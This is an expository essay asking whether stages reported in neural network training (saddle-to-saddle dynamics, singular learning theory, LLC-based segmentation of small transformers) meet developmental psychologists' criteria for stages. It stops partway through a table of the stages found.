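# Do the stages found in neural network training meet psychologists' criteria for stages?

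## What psychologists ask of a stage, and how a training run is recorded

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers through thousands or millions of small corrections until the function does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a text. Researchers often divide this process into stages. Some look for plateaus in a measure of the network's complexity, others look for bends in the curve that tracks its errors, and others use a statistical procedure to find the divisions from a table of measurements.

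Researchers disagree about what the stages are. Some think they are real features of training, which good enough measurements would show again and again. Others think training changes continuously and researchers choose where to divide it. A third view is that training consists of very many small transitions, so a short list of stages mostly shows which transitions were big enough to notice.

Developmental psychologists have argued about whether children develop in stages since Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist whose stage theory dominated the field in the mid-twentieth century. They have proposed criteria for calling something a stage and raised some good objections to those criteria. The criteria were designed for children and may not suit networks, but they separate questions that the word "stage" tends to combine. For example, a change can be sudden without being a change in kind, and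 events can follow a fixed order without any of them being a stage.

### Stages that describe and stages that explain

In the best-known version of Piaget's theory, a child passes through four stages. In the sensorimotor stage, an infant's intelligence lies in its actions. The preoperational stage brings thought about absent things, the concrete-operational stage (from about six or seven) brings logical reasoning about objects, and the formal-operational stage (from about eleven) brings reasoning about hypotheses. Winstanley (2022) recounts in *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages* that Piaget wrote mostly of three or four stages but occasionally of five or six. Piaget nevertheless considered the stages natural divisions, and he compared them to the classification of animals and plants, which biologists need before they can start analysis.

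*The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* (Brainerd, 1978) quotes Piaget's denial that real stages could be "a product of subjective cuts arbitrarily made by the research worker" in a continuous development. Brainerd, a psychologist, thought Piaget had not justified this claim. Brainerd's argument depends on a distinction between two uses of the word "stage".

Most stage theories are descriptive. A theorist takes a behaviour that changes with age, divides the change into a few consecutive segments, and names them. Piaget's stages of cardinal number are a simple case. At stage I the child cannot match the items of one set one-to-one with the items of another. At stage II the child can match them but loses the match when someone disturbs the arrangement, and at stage III the child keeps it. Brainerd accepted such schemes as descriptions but argued that they are typically arbitrary,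 because the theorist chooses the cuts for economy or elegance and several different schemes could describe the same child equally well. He also quotes the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, who proposed taking "snapshots" of a changing system at certain instants and letting those stand for its stages. Researchers do something similar when they save copies of a neural network during training.

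An explanatory stage must describe behaviours that change and name a common cause for them. The theorist must also be able to measure that cause independently of the behaviours, which Brainerd treated as the litmus test. His example of a stage that fails comes from psychoanalysis. A mother asks why her one-year-old sucks his thumb and is told that he is in the oral stage. The theory posits psychodynamic processes behind mouth-centred behaviour, but nobody can measure those processes except by watching that behaviour, so the answer only restates that he sucks his thumb.

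His example of a successful use of stages was salamander development. The anatomist G. E. Coghill divided the motor development of *Amblystoma* embryos into five stages, from muscular contraction to swimming, and paired each with neurological events that he could measure separately. Saying that an embryo contracts at a light touch "because it is in the flexure stage" is informative, since the stage refers to something in the nervous system that an anatomist can check without testing the embryo's response to touch.

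Is this too much to ask? The philosopher Robert Ennis thought so, in a commentary that the journal printed with Brainerd's article. Physicists, chemists and biologists used atoms, molecules and genes in explanations before they could measure any of them independently, and the evidence for these things was simply the facts that they explained. Ennis seems right about the history. But atoms accounted for a wide variety of facts, as he himself observed, and a stage that someone infers from a single curve accounts for that curve and nothing else. A reasonable middle position, which Ennis found hints of in Brainerd's own text, asks for at least two different kinds of evidence. (Ennis thought even this stricter than necessary for escaping circularity, though not for a sophisticated theory.)

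John and Janice Baldwin, sociologists who studied play in primates, concluded that the causes of development were more worth studying than its stages. An infant monkey first clings to its mother, later explores its surroundings, and later still plays with other young monkeys, so an observer will naturally see stages. The Baldwins traced the progression to causes that vary continuously, chiefly the level of stimulation that the infant finds rewarding, which gradually rises as the infant gets used to things. Laboratory monkeys tend to go through the sequence more slowly, and under some conditions social play never appears. The Baldwins' case matters for any process driven by small steps because it shows that apparent stages are compatible with a smooth cause.

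### Piaget's five criteria

Piaget could not name and measure the specific causes of his stages. Instead, he offered five empirical criteria and held that data meeting them would show that the stages were real.

Most of Piaget's followers relied on the criterion of *invariant sequence*, which requires stages to come in the same order everywhere, though the ages may differ. If children in New Guinea grasp Euclidean geometry years later than children in Geneva, the theory can still hold, provided that both groups grasp topological relations (such as inside and outside) first. Brainerd objected that some orders are fixed trivially, because the later skill contains the earlier one by definition. The order also depends on how coarsely one describes it. Fischer and Bullock (1984), in *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children*, imagine a boy who masters the social role of father before that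 of mother, and a girl who does the reverse. The two children follow different sequences if each role is named, but the same sequence if it is described more abstractly as one role, then two roles, then a relation between roles.

*Cognitive structure* is the criterion that each stage has its own overall organisation, which accounts for the stage's main behaviours. Piaget described these structures in algebra. In one of his tasks, a snail moves along a strip of cardboard while the cardboard slides along a table, and the child has to work out where the snail ends up relative to a fixed line. This system has four transformations: changing nothing, reversing the snail, reversing the board, and reversing both. Applying any two in succession has the same effect as one of the four, so they form what mathematicians call a group. Piaget reported that children do not solve the problem until adolescence,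 and concluded that this group is a structure of adolescent thought.

Brainerd answered that the group describes the snail problem rather than the child. He added that younger children solve other problems of the same form, such as judging whether two rows still hold the same number of objects after someone spreads one out. Thomas Berndt, another commentator, replied that a child needs only one of the transformations to solve the row task, not the whole group. Berndt seems right about that task, but he also concedes the general point that a correct solution doesn't establish which structure produced it. The same applies when a network gets an answer right.

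Two further criteria concern how stages connect. *Integration* means that the structures of one stage survive as parts of the next. For example, formal operations take concrete operations as their material. *Consolidation* means that each stage completes what earlier stages prepared and prepares for the next, which Winstanley calls completion and preparation. It is hard to say what observation would refute a claim of consolidation, and Brainerd notes that some writers wanted to drop the criterion as superfluous.

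*Equilibration* is the vaguest of Piaget's five criteria and perhaps the most interesting for the study of training. Piaget saw each stage as a temporary equilibrium, more stable than the one before. Brainerd inferred that bursts of rapid acquisition should alternate with periods of relative quiet. He thought this was the only criterion that, if confirmed, should persuade a careful investigator that the behaviours of a stage belong together naturally, although the investigator would still have to find the cause. Children's development did not fit the prediction. Some concrete-operational skills, such as putting things in order, appear a stage early, most arrive gradually over the primary-school years, and a few, such as comparing a class with its subclass, appear only at the age of formal operations. A researcher who looks for plateaus in a training run is looking for roughly the pattern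 that Brainerd could not find in Piaget's data.

### Flavell's four properties, and his doubts about two of them

In 1971 the American psychologist John Flavell examined four ideas people attach to the word "stage": qualitative change, abruptness, concurrence and structure. Structure is close to Piaget's criterion of the same name.

One criterion is *qualitative change*. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, credit Flavell with the point that moving from one stage to another entails a major reorganisation of thought, not just more of the same ability. It is hard to decide how large the reorganisation must be. A child who learns to add can do something new in kind, but Fischer and Bullock remark that learning one such concept hardly deserves to count as a new level of development.

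*Abruptness* is the property that most people picture first, but it has found little support in studies of children. Brainerd cites Flavell among the reviewers who had found that skills develop smoothly throughout the age range of a stage. Gradual change need not rule out qualitative change. Winstanley describes a view on which the process leading from one equilibrium to the next is continuous, but the structure at the end differs in kind from the structure at the start. Researchers who want to test for a jump can look for the "catastrophe flags", a list of signs that van der Maas and Molenaar took from the mathematics of systems that switch between stable states. They also insisted that the causes must vary smoothly, because a sudden change in conditions can produce a sudden change in behaviour without the system reorganising itself.

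*Concurrence* requires the abilities that belong to a stage to appear together. The standard counterexample comes from Piaget's own research. A child who understands that a ball of clay keeps its amount when its shape changes should, by the same reasoning, understand that it keeps its weight and volume. But children reliably master amount first, then weight, then volume. Piaget called such lags among tasks of the same structure *horizontal décalage*. Culture also affects the timing. Winstanley cites a study by Pierre Dasen in which Inuit and Aboriginal Australian children acquired spatial concepts faster than Ebrié children in Ivory Coast, who mostly acquired conservation faster.

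In response to such evidence, Flavell suggested that simultaneous acquisition was not crucial to stage theory. Berndt, who reports this in his commentary on Brainerd, pointed out that a stage can explain a behaviour by bringing it under a description of the child's thinking, much as a law explains an instance, but only if that description is general. Anyone who gives up simultaneous acquisition needs some other evidence of generality, or the explanation becomes circular again. Berndt said that the question of what that evidence might be was unanswered.

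Flavell was a little more hopeful when he returned to the subject in 1982. He proposed that a child's abilities might be more uniform at the beginning and end of an acquisition than in the middle, and more uniform in some domains than in others. If so, a test for concurrence could fail merely because someone ran it halfway through the change.

In the mid-1980s Fischer and Bullock stated that children do not develop in stages as traditionally defined. They described change as gradual, with different rates in different domains and different paths for different children. Their review kept a weaker notion of stages, with orderly sequences within a domain and occasional large reorganisations across many domains. It proposed two signs of such a reorganisation, a spurt on some continuous scale and a temporary drop in the stability of behaviour. So a training run that fails some of the criteria for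 stages is no different in that respect from child development.

### The record of a training run

A neural network's *parameters* are its adjustable numbers, and a large language model has billions of them. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs miss their targets. A language model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. In one *training step*, the training program runs the network on a small batch of data, computes the loss, and slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that should lower the loss. A plot of the loss against the number of steps is called the *loss curve*.

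A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment of training. Developmental psychologists have nothing comparable, since a researcher can reload a checkpoint years later, give it any number of tests without it learning from them, and remove parts of it to see what breaks. But the spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely a researcher can measure the speed of a change. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a change that takes 50 steps and one that takes 900 may look identical.

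The *seed* is the random number that fixes a run's starting parameters, the order of its data, or both. Training again with only the seed changed is the nearest equivalent to observing a second child, and the obvious way to find out whether an order of events was an accident of one run.

Much of the evidence about stages concerns a few abilities of language models. An *n-gram* is a sequence of *n* consecutive tokens, and *n-gram prediction* means predicting the next token from only the last few, according to how often such sequences occur in the training data. For example, a model that uses bigrams, or two-token sequences, will favour "York" after "New" whatever the text is about. *In-context learning* means using information in the text at hand to do better on the rest of that text, while the parameters stay fixed. For example, a model might read three English words with their French translations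 and then translate a fourth.

Most language models are built from a stack of layers, many of which contain *attention heads*. At each position in the text, an attention head gives different weights to the earlier positions and carries information forward from them. An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If "Mr Okafor" appeared on the first page of a story and "Mr" has just appeared again, an induction head raises the probability of "Okafor". It can do this even if the name never occurred in training, which a table of n-gram frequencies could not do.

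Psychologists and machine-learning researchers use some terms differently, so their meanings need to be fixed here. A *segmentation* is any procedure that divides a training run into consecutive periods, using the loss, a complexity measure such as the local learning coefficient, or many statistics together. A *boundary* is the training step at which a segmentation places a division. In psychology, a *stage* is a stable way of functioning between two *transitions*, which are the changes from one stage to the next. In papers about training, a stage is any period that the segmentation returned. This is a much weaker definition, because a procedure set to find five periods will return five even when the underlying change is perfectly smooth.

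### The criteria as questions about a network

Brainerd wrote about children and did not extend his distinction to networks, but it applies to them with little difficulty. Suppose that a segmentation puts a boundary at the step where a model's in-context learning improves, and someone asks why the model handles repeated names better after that step. Answering "Because it has entered the in-context-learning stage" repeats the mistake in the thumb-sucking example. A better explanation, closer to Coghill's for salamanders, would attribute the improvement to induction heads, which a researcher can identify from their attention weights on a test text, and would include evidence that disabling those heads removes the improvement.

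The other criteria need more adjustment to apply to networks. Neither Piaget nor Flavell proposed the questions in the table below, and someone else might adapt the criteria differently. Structure, for instance, could refer to the organisation of a network's behaviour. The table applies it to the network's internal parts, because researchers can examine them directly, and covers behaviour under concurrence. The adaptation of consolidation is the least certain, for the same reason that consolidation was hard to test in children.

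| Criterion | Question about a training run | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural division, as opposed to a subjective cut | Do different measures and different segmentations put the boundaries at about the same steps? | The boundaries move when the researcher changes the measure or the number of periods |
| Independent cause | Does something measured apart from the behaviour account for the behaviour of the period? | The only evidence for the stage is the curve or behaviour that the stage is meant to explain |
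| Qualitative change | Does the network do the task in a different way after the boundary? | The same mechanism operates on both sides and merely gets stronger |
| Abruptness | Is change at the boundary much faster than change on either side of it? | Closely spaced checkpoints show a steady slope, or the jump follows a sudden change in the training settings |
| Concurrence | Do the abilities assigned to one stage appear together? | The abilities appear at widely separated steps |
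| Structural coherence | Do layers, heads and other components reorganise together into one arrangement? | Components change at unrelated times, or one changes while the rest stay as they were |
| Invariant sequence | Do the stages keep their order under other seeds, other data and other network sizes? | Runs reach similar final abilities by different orders |
| Integration | Do later mechanisms use earlier ones as parts? | The later ability develops normally when the researcher blocks the earlier mechanism |
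| Consolidation | Does each period complete earlier preparations and contain groundwork for the next? | Nothing measurable inside the network foreshadows the next period's abilities |
| Equilibration | Do bursts of change alternate with quiet periods, and are later periods harder to disturb? | The rate of change is constant, or late periods are as easy to disturb as early ones |

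## The theories behind the view that training has real stages

Two mathematical theories support the view that training has real stages. *Saddle-to-saddle dynamics* describes how a network's parameters change over time, and predicts long periods of little learning broken by short bursts of it. *Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for a class of statistical models that includes neural networks, predicts sudden switches between solutions as the amount of data grows. In both theories, simple and inaccurate solutions come before complex and accurate ones. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics is a theory of training, at least for simple networks, but singular learning theory is about Bayesian inference, so its supporters need a further argument to connect it to training.

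### Why learning should come in bursts

The loss is like the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each parameter. Training moves the network downhill, slowly where the slope is gentle. A *saddle* is a point where the ground is level but falls away in at least one direction, like a mountain pass. Near a saddle, the network almost stops, and its loss curve stays flat until the parameters drift far enough to reach a steeper downward slope. If the network passes several saddles, each lower than the last, its loss curve falls in steps.

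Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the timing of learning in *deep linear networks*. The simplest such network multiplies its input by one table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then multiplies the result by a second table. A single table could compute anything the two compute together, but learning is different with two because the effect of changing a weight in one table depends on the weights in the other.

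The same three authors give a small example in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018). The network receives an item (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and must produce its properties, such as moving, flying or having petals. The singular value decomposition, a standard piece of matrix algebra, splits the correlations between items and properties into independent patterns, or *modes*. One mode separates the animals from the plants. Others separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. Each mode has a strength *s*, which measures how much of the correlation it accounts for, and the animal–plant mode is stronger than the finer ones.

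Let *u* be the strength that a mode has reached inside the network so far. Saxe and colleagues showed that it grows according to

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where the unit of time is a constant that depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow while *u* is tiny, because it is proportional to *u*. It speeds up, and then slows again as *u* approaches *s*. The result is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. A mode that starts at size u₀ reaches half its final strength at

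t = (1/(2s)) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

Strong modes therefore arrive earlier, and small starting weights delay everything. Here are the times at which two modes, one four times as strong as the other, reach a tenth, half and nine tenths of their final strength:

| Starting size u₀ | Mode strength s | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 2.36 | 3.45 | 4.55 |
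| 0.1 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 2.20 |

With smaller starting weights, the strong mode is nearly complete at 1.31 and the weak one has hardly begun before 2.36. The loss curve is almost flat in between, so learning appears to have two stages. With larger starting weights, the weak mode is already rising when the strong one starts rising quickly, and the two rises overlap. Both cases use the same architecture and data and differ only in the size of the starting weights, which determines whether learning looks staged or continuous.

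The formula also shows that the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.2/*s*, whatever the starting size. Smaller starting weights lengthen the wait before the rise without changing how long the rise takes. So when Saxe and colleagues write that the transition can be "arbitrarily sharp", they mean sharp relative to the time before it. There is also no special starting size at which stages appear. For these two strengths, the rises stop overlapping when u₀ falls below about 0.016, but measuring from 5% to 95% would change that figure.

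Depth also affects when the modes are learned. In a network with a single table of weights, every mode approaches its final strength along an exponential curve with the same time constant, so all the modes reach it at about the same time.

Saxe and colleagues proposed the deep network as a model of how children acquire concepts. Children generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and sometimes believe things that experience can't have taught them, such as that worms have bones. Similarly, while the animal–plant mode is growing, the network's output for "salmon can fly" rises, because the canary is an animal and flies. The output falls again once the mode that separates the canary from the salmon has grown. A network with one table of weights never makes this kind of temporary error. The resemblance is qualitative, since the model reproduces the general pattern of the findings but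 not children's actual ages or scores.

Deep linear networks seem to pass Brainerd's test for an independent cause, though he never applied it to networks. Before training begins, a researcher can compute the strengths of the modes from the training data, measure the starting weights, and predict when each burst will come. The cause is also smooth. One equation holds throughout and nothing switches on at a boundary, so these stages are rather like those the Baldwins saw in monkeys.

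To get an exact solution, Saxe and colleagues assumed uncorrelated inputs, a very small learning rate, and starting weights that match across the two tables and keep the modes from interfering with each other. Simulations that started from small random weights still followed the formula closely. So did a network with a nonlinear activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output), although they warned that this probably depended on the problem.

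### Extending the argument to transformers

Most language models are *transformers*, which are layered networks with attention heads, and they are far harder to analyse. Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, proved that a simplified transformer learns in stages. The stages concern the *rank* of the weight matrices inside the attention heads, which is the number of independent directions in which a matrix acts.

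If the starting weights all have a size of roughly α, each stage lasts for a time proportional to log(1/α). Nearly all of that time is a plateau, and the jump at the end takes no longer as α shrinks. At each jump, the rank rises by at most one, in one head. During a plateau, the small weights grow exponentially at different rates, so one of them reaches a noticeable size while the others are still negligible. The network then settles near a new resting point, and another plateau begins.

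The proof assumes that the weight matrices are zero off the diagonal and that only the attention weights are trained. It also assumes tiny starting weights, a smooth activation function, infinitely small training steps and no exact ties over which weight starts growing quickly next. Exact ties are unlikely, but with starting weights of realistic size, a near-tie would presumably blur two stages into one, as in the lower half of the table above.

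Boix-Adserà and colleagues then dropped these assumptions and trained ordinary transformers on images and on Wikipedia text. The rank of the difference between the trained and starting weights grew gradually during training and stayed low, and this pattern was more pronounced when the starting weights were smaller. This supports the claim that complexity increases during training. It is weaker evidence for stages, because the main measurements used a smooth version of rank, averaged over the heads of a layer, and showed a gradual rise. Averaging could hide jumps in individual heads, but those jumps would still need to be demonstrated.

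Two years later, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) gave a more general account in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They treat neurons, attention heads and convolutional kernels (the small filters in many image networks) as "units", and start from the fact that a wide network contains narrower ones. Adding a second unit whose weights are all zero to the best one-unit network leaves its function unchanged and, for many architectures, the slope of the loss is still zero. The best one-unit solution is therefore a resting point of the two-unit network, and usually a saddle, because the loss would fall if the second unit's weights grew. The same construction leads from two units to three, and so on.

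Paths also connect these saddles. Two units with identical weights receive identical corrections, so they stay identical, and the network behaves as if it had one fewer unit. If training stays close to such paths, the network starts using one or a few new units at a time. Zhang and colleagues call a solution simpler if the architecture needs fewer units to express it.

Training stays near the paths in linear networks because the modes have unequal strengths, as before. In a simplified form of attention, it stays near them because a head's growth rate depends on the square of its size, so small differences in starting size widen as the heads grow. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v². If two heads obey it and start at 0.010 and 0.008, the smaller has reached only about 0.04 when the larger reaches 1.

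The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, so the theory can be tested. If the stages come from a race among heads, adding heads should shorten the plateaus, because the leading heads will start closer together. Adding neurons to a linear network should have little effect on its plateaus. Giving all the modes equal strength should remove every plateau except the initial one in a linear network, but only shorten the plateaus in the attention network. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues matched all these predictions. The result about heads may not carry over to full-sized transformers, but if it does, stages will be hardest to see in the largest models.

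Zhang and colleagues also expect stages only if training starts near one of the paths for a narrower network and leaves each saddle along such a path. Large random starting weights violate the first condition. Networks with the tanh activation function, a common S-shaped function, violate the second and probably do not go from saddle to saddle in general. The analysis of how training moves covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic, though some deeper networks behaved the same way in simulations. It is also unknown whether the list of resting points is complete. If it were, a plateau would be far more informative than its flatness alone, because the network at every plateau would be computing something a narrower network could compute.

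Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, proved that training certain two-layer networks finds the relevant inputs in sequence, going from saddle to saddle. They conjecture that the total learning time depends on how hierarchical the target function is. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied deep networks with the common ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They showed that the best direction for leaving the saddle at the origin is biased towards low rank in the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, so the guaranteed factor is only two at layer 16. This result covers only the first escape, and a theory of stages needs to cover the later ones as well.

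### How singular learning theory measures complexity

Singular learning theory begins with Bayesian inference. A Bayesian statistician works with a probability distribution over all possible parameter settings rather than adjusting a single setting. She uses *n* samples of data to raise the probability of the settings that fit and lower the probability of the rest. The resulting distribution is the *posterior*.

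In the models of introductory statistics, the posterior narrows smoothly around one best parameter setting as the amount of data grows. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this "regular" case with neural networks, whose parameters can often change without affecting the loss. Watanabe called models with this degeneracy "singular" and showed that their posteriors can jump from one region of parameter space to another.

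The *local learning coefficient*, or LLC, measures how degenerate the landscape is around a given setting. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, define it by volume. Start at a minimum of the loss and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

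where c is a constant, m is a second geometric quantity that matters less, and the exponent λ is the LLC.

If a model has one parameter *w* and its loss is w², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near the minimum, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the w² interval by a factor of 100 but the w⁴ interval only by a factor of 10. A parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. In simple cases, then, the LLC is half the number of parameters that the data determine, and a low value means that the solution leaves many parameters free, which is why researchers read the LLC as a measure of complexity.

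The posterior probability of a region of settings follows from this volume, at least roughly. With *n* samples, a setting whose average loss is higher by δ has its weight multiplied by e^(−nδ). Only settings within about 1/n of the region's minimum loss L keep much weight, and their volume is about n^(−λ). The region's total weight is therefore about e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the leading terms of Watanabe's *free energy* formula:

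F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior probability. Free energy includes a term for poor fit, which grows in proportion to the number of samples, *n*, and a term for complexity, which grows only logarithmically with *n*. A simple, inaccurate solution can therefore have lower free energy than an accurate one when there are few samples, but with enough samples the accurate one will have the lower free energy, however complex it is.

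One solution can overtake another suddenly. Suppose that solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A, and an LLC 10 higher. Their free energies are equal when 0.01*n* = 10 ln *n*, which happens near *n* = 9,100. The odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of A at about 8,600 samples to 100 to 1 in favour of B at about 9,630. This reversal happens within about 6% of the critical sample size on either side, although both terms of the formula change smoothly. Larger gaps make the reversal more sudden. If both gaps were ten times larger, it would be centred on the same *n* but happen within about 0.6% on either side.

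Here *n* is the number of samples in a Bayesian inference, not the time spent training. Plotting the posterior against *n* compares separate, completed inferences from smaller and larger datasets. Training adjusts a single set of parameters a little at each step and may use the same samples many times. The free energy formula has no term for training steps or for what lies between A and B. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) describe a similar trade-off in terms of data compression, which also depends on the amount of training data. They predict that learners given more data will move from simple, misleading shortcuts to more complex features.

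### A toy model in which both kinds of transition occur

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared Bayesian inference and training in a very small network. The network must compress six input numbers, only one of which is non-zero at a time, into two hidden numbers and then reconstruct them. It represents each input as an arrow in a plane, and the arrows tend to form regular polygons. A pentagon represents five inputs and neglects the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six. They proved that such polygons are critical points of the loss. The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon (0.048 against 0.069) but a higher calculated LLC (8.5 against 7).

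The theory's prediction matched the experiment well in the Bayesian half of the study. The free energy formula, including estimates of its smaller terms, predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon near *n* = 600. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior with ten datasets at each of many values of *n* and found the switch between 600 and 700. (An LLC gap of 1.5 is small, so this switch should be much more gradual than the one in the example above.) Below *n* = 400, their method had trouble telling the polygons apart, and they advised against reading much into the agreement there.

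Chen and colleagues then trained the network by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The loss curves had plateaus at heights that matched the same family of polygons, and when the loss fell from one plateau to the next, the estimated LLC rose. This is good evidence that the two processes move through the same landscape and tend to do so in the same general direction. It is weaker evidence of how often stages arise spontaneously, because they started one set of runs near a four-sided arrangement to bring out the transitions, and the other set at samples from a posterior with few data.

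The transitions themselves matched less well. Chen and colleagues never saw training go from the pentagon to the hexagon, which was the clearest Bayesian transition. Some runs instead went from the pentagon to a variant of it with the same LLC as the hexagon but a higher loss. The leading terms of the free energy formula therefore give that variant a higher free energy than the hexagon at every sample size. A posterior can move to a distant region as soon as that region has the lower free energy, but training moves in small steps, and regions of higher loss may block its path. Chen and colleagues write that there is "no *necessary* relation" between the two kinds of transition.

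They proposed a weaker link, the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*. It holds that whenever training goes from one solution to another, a Bayesian transition exists between the same two solutions. A Bayesian transition may still have no counterpart in training. Of the eight training transitions they list, six seemed to have a Bayesian antecedent, and the analysis of the other two was inconclusive. That is encouraging for a network this small. Even if the hypothesis were true of every network, it could not be used to predict when a transition will happen in training.

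According to Lee and colleagues, supporters of singular learning theory now deal with the gap by modelling the path of training as an idealised Bayesian process, deriving predictions from it, and testing those in networks trained the usual way. One prediction is that a training example's influence on other examples can peak or change sign at a transition. Lee and colleagues tested this in Saxe's deep linear network with a hierarchy of animals and plants. Training on "dog" at first helped the network with "sparrow", while the network was learning to separate animals from plants. It later made performance on "sparrow" worse, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the "dog" example gave a similar pattern.

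The prediction held, but this test can't show that the Bayesian picture was needed to explain the result. Lee and colleagues also derived the changing influence from the growth of the modes, which Saxe's theory already describes without a posterior. A better test would use a network for which the two theories make different predictions.

### Could the learning coefficient be Brainerd's independent cause?

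Those who believe the stages are real would like the LLC to do for training what Coghill's neurological measurements did for salamanders. Whether it can depends partly on how researchers measure it. Hoogland and colleagues start from a checkpoint and run a program that takes small noisy steps around its parameters, pulled both towards low loss and back towards the checkpoint. They average the loss at the points the program visits, subtract the loss at the checkpoint, and scale the difference to estimate the LLC. The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum, but they apply the estimator throughout training and report stable results.

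The LLC provides information that the loss curve doesn't, since the valleys w² and w⁴ have the same minimum loss but different LLCs. But the estimate is calculated entirely from losses, which measure behaviour. Estimating an LLC is more like disturbing an embryo's nerves slightly at random and recording how much worse it swims than like Coghill's study of anatomy. The result depends on the nervous system but doesn't identify any part of it, so by Brainerd's standard the LLC is at best partly independent of behaviour.

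The case for treating the LLC as a cause is stronger in Bayesian inference, where it appears in the formula that determines which solution dominates, than in training, where the evidence is a correlation. The title of Hoogland and colleagues' paper says that degeneracy drives development, but they report that changes in the LLC coincide with changes in structure and behaviour, and they acknowledge that the general connection between the Bayesian process and training "remains to be understood". To show that degeneracy causes the stages, someone would have to alter the degeneracy of the landscape, hold other things as constant as possible, and see whether the stages moved.

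Because the LLC is a single number, it also can't explain why one ability improved and another didn't, since a rise in it is compatible with almost any new ability. The LLC could still be one of the two kinds of evidence that Ennis's middle position requires, with a mechanism such as induction heads as the other, particularly if the LLC changed at a step where the loss curve showed no visible change.

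## Training divided at plateaus of the learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues have made the most explicit attempt to divide a transformer's training into stages. They trained small transformers, estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, and put a boundary wherever it briefly stopped changing. They then looked for changes in the network's behaviour and internal parts during each period, to check that the division was meaningful.

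Hoogland, Wang and colleagues released the first version of their study, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), in February 2024. The latest version is from August 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the study that year as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025). Their claims became more cautious between the two versions. In 2024 they wrote that in-context learning emerges in "discrete developmental stages". They now write that training "can be divided into distinct periods of change" in degeneracy, and they call the stages approximate and the link between degeneracy and development suggestive.

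### From checkpoints to boundaries

The study covers two kinds of learning. The main language model has two layers with eight attention heads each and about 3.4 million parameters. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They kept the learning rate constant, which meets van der Maas and Molenaar's requirement that conditions not change suddenly.

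The other network is a transformer with about 52,000 parameters that learns *linear regression* from examples. Each training sequence has its own hidden rule, which multiplies four input numbers by four weights, sums the products and adds a little noise. The network sees up to eight inputs in turn, with the correct answers to the earlier ones, and must predict the next answer. Because the rule changes with each sequence, the network can't rely on memorising it and has to work it out from the earlier examples. Training lasted 500,000 steps, with the learning rate rising for the first half and falling for the second.

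To find the boundaries between stages, the researchers first ran the noisy sampler at each checkpoint. For the language model, they used 20 random walks of 200 steps each. Computing the whole LLC curve took about 200 hours on a graphics processor, compared with about 6 hours to train the model. They reused the same random noise at every checkpoint to make the curve smoother. They then fitted a smooth curve through the noisy estimates using a statistical method called a Gaussian process, and calculated the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step.

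A boundary goes wherever this slope is zero. If the LLC levels off and then continues in the same direction, the slope may come close to zero without reaching it. They therefore also place a boundary at the flattest point if the slope there is within a small threshold of zero, called the *tolerance*.

### What changed between the boundaries

The procedure divided each network's training into five stages. The changes in loss and LLC in this table come from the 2024 version, and the regression figures are for one of five runs.

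| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | The language model learned bigram frequencies |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | It began to use token positions and learned common longer n-grams |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | The first half of the induction circuit began to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
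| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | The regression model learned the best prediction that ignores context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to infer the rule from examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Many weights shrank towards zero, and unusually large inputs caused more errors |
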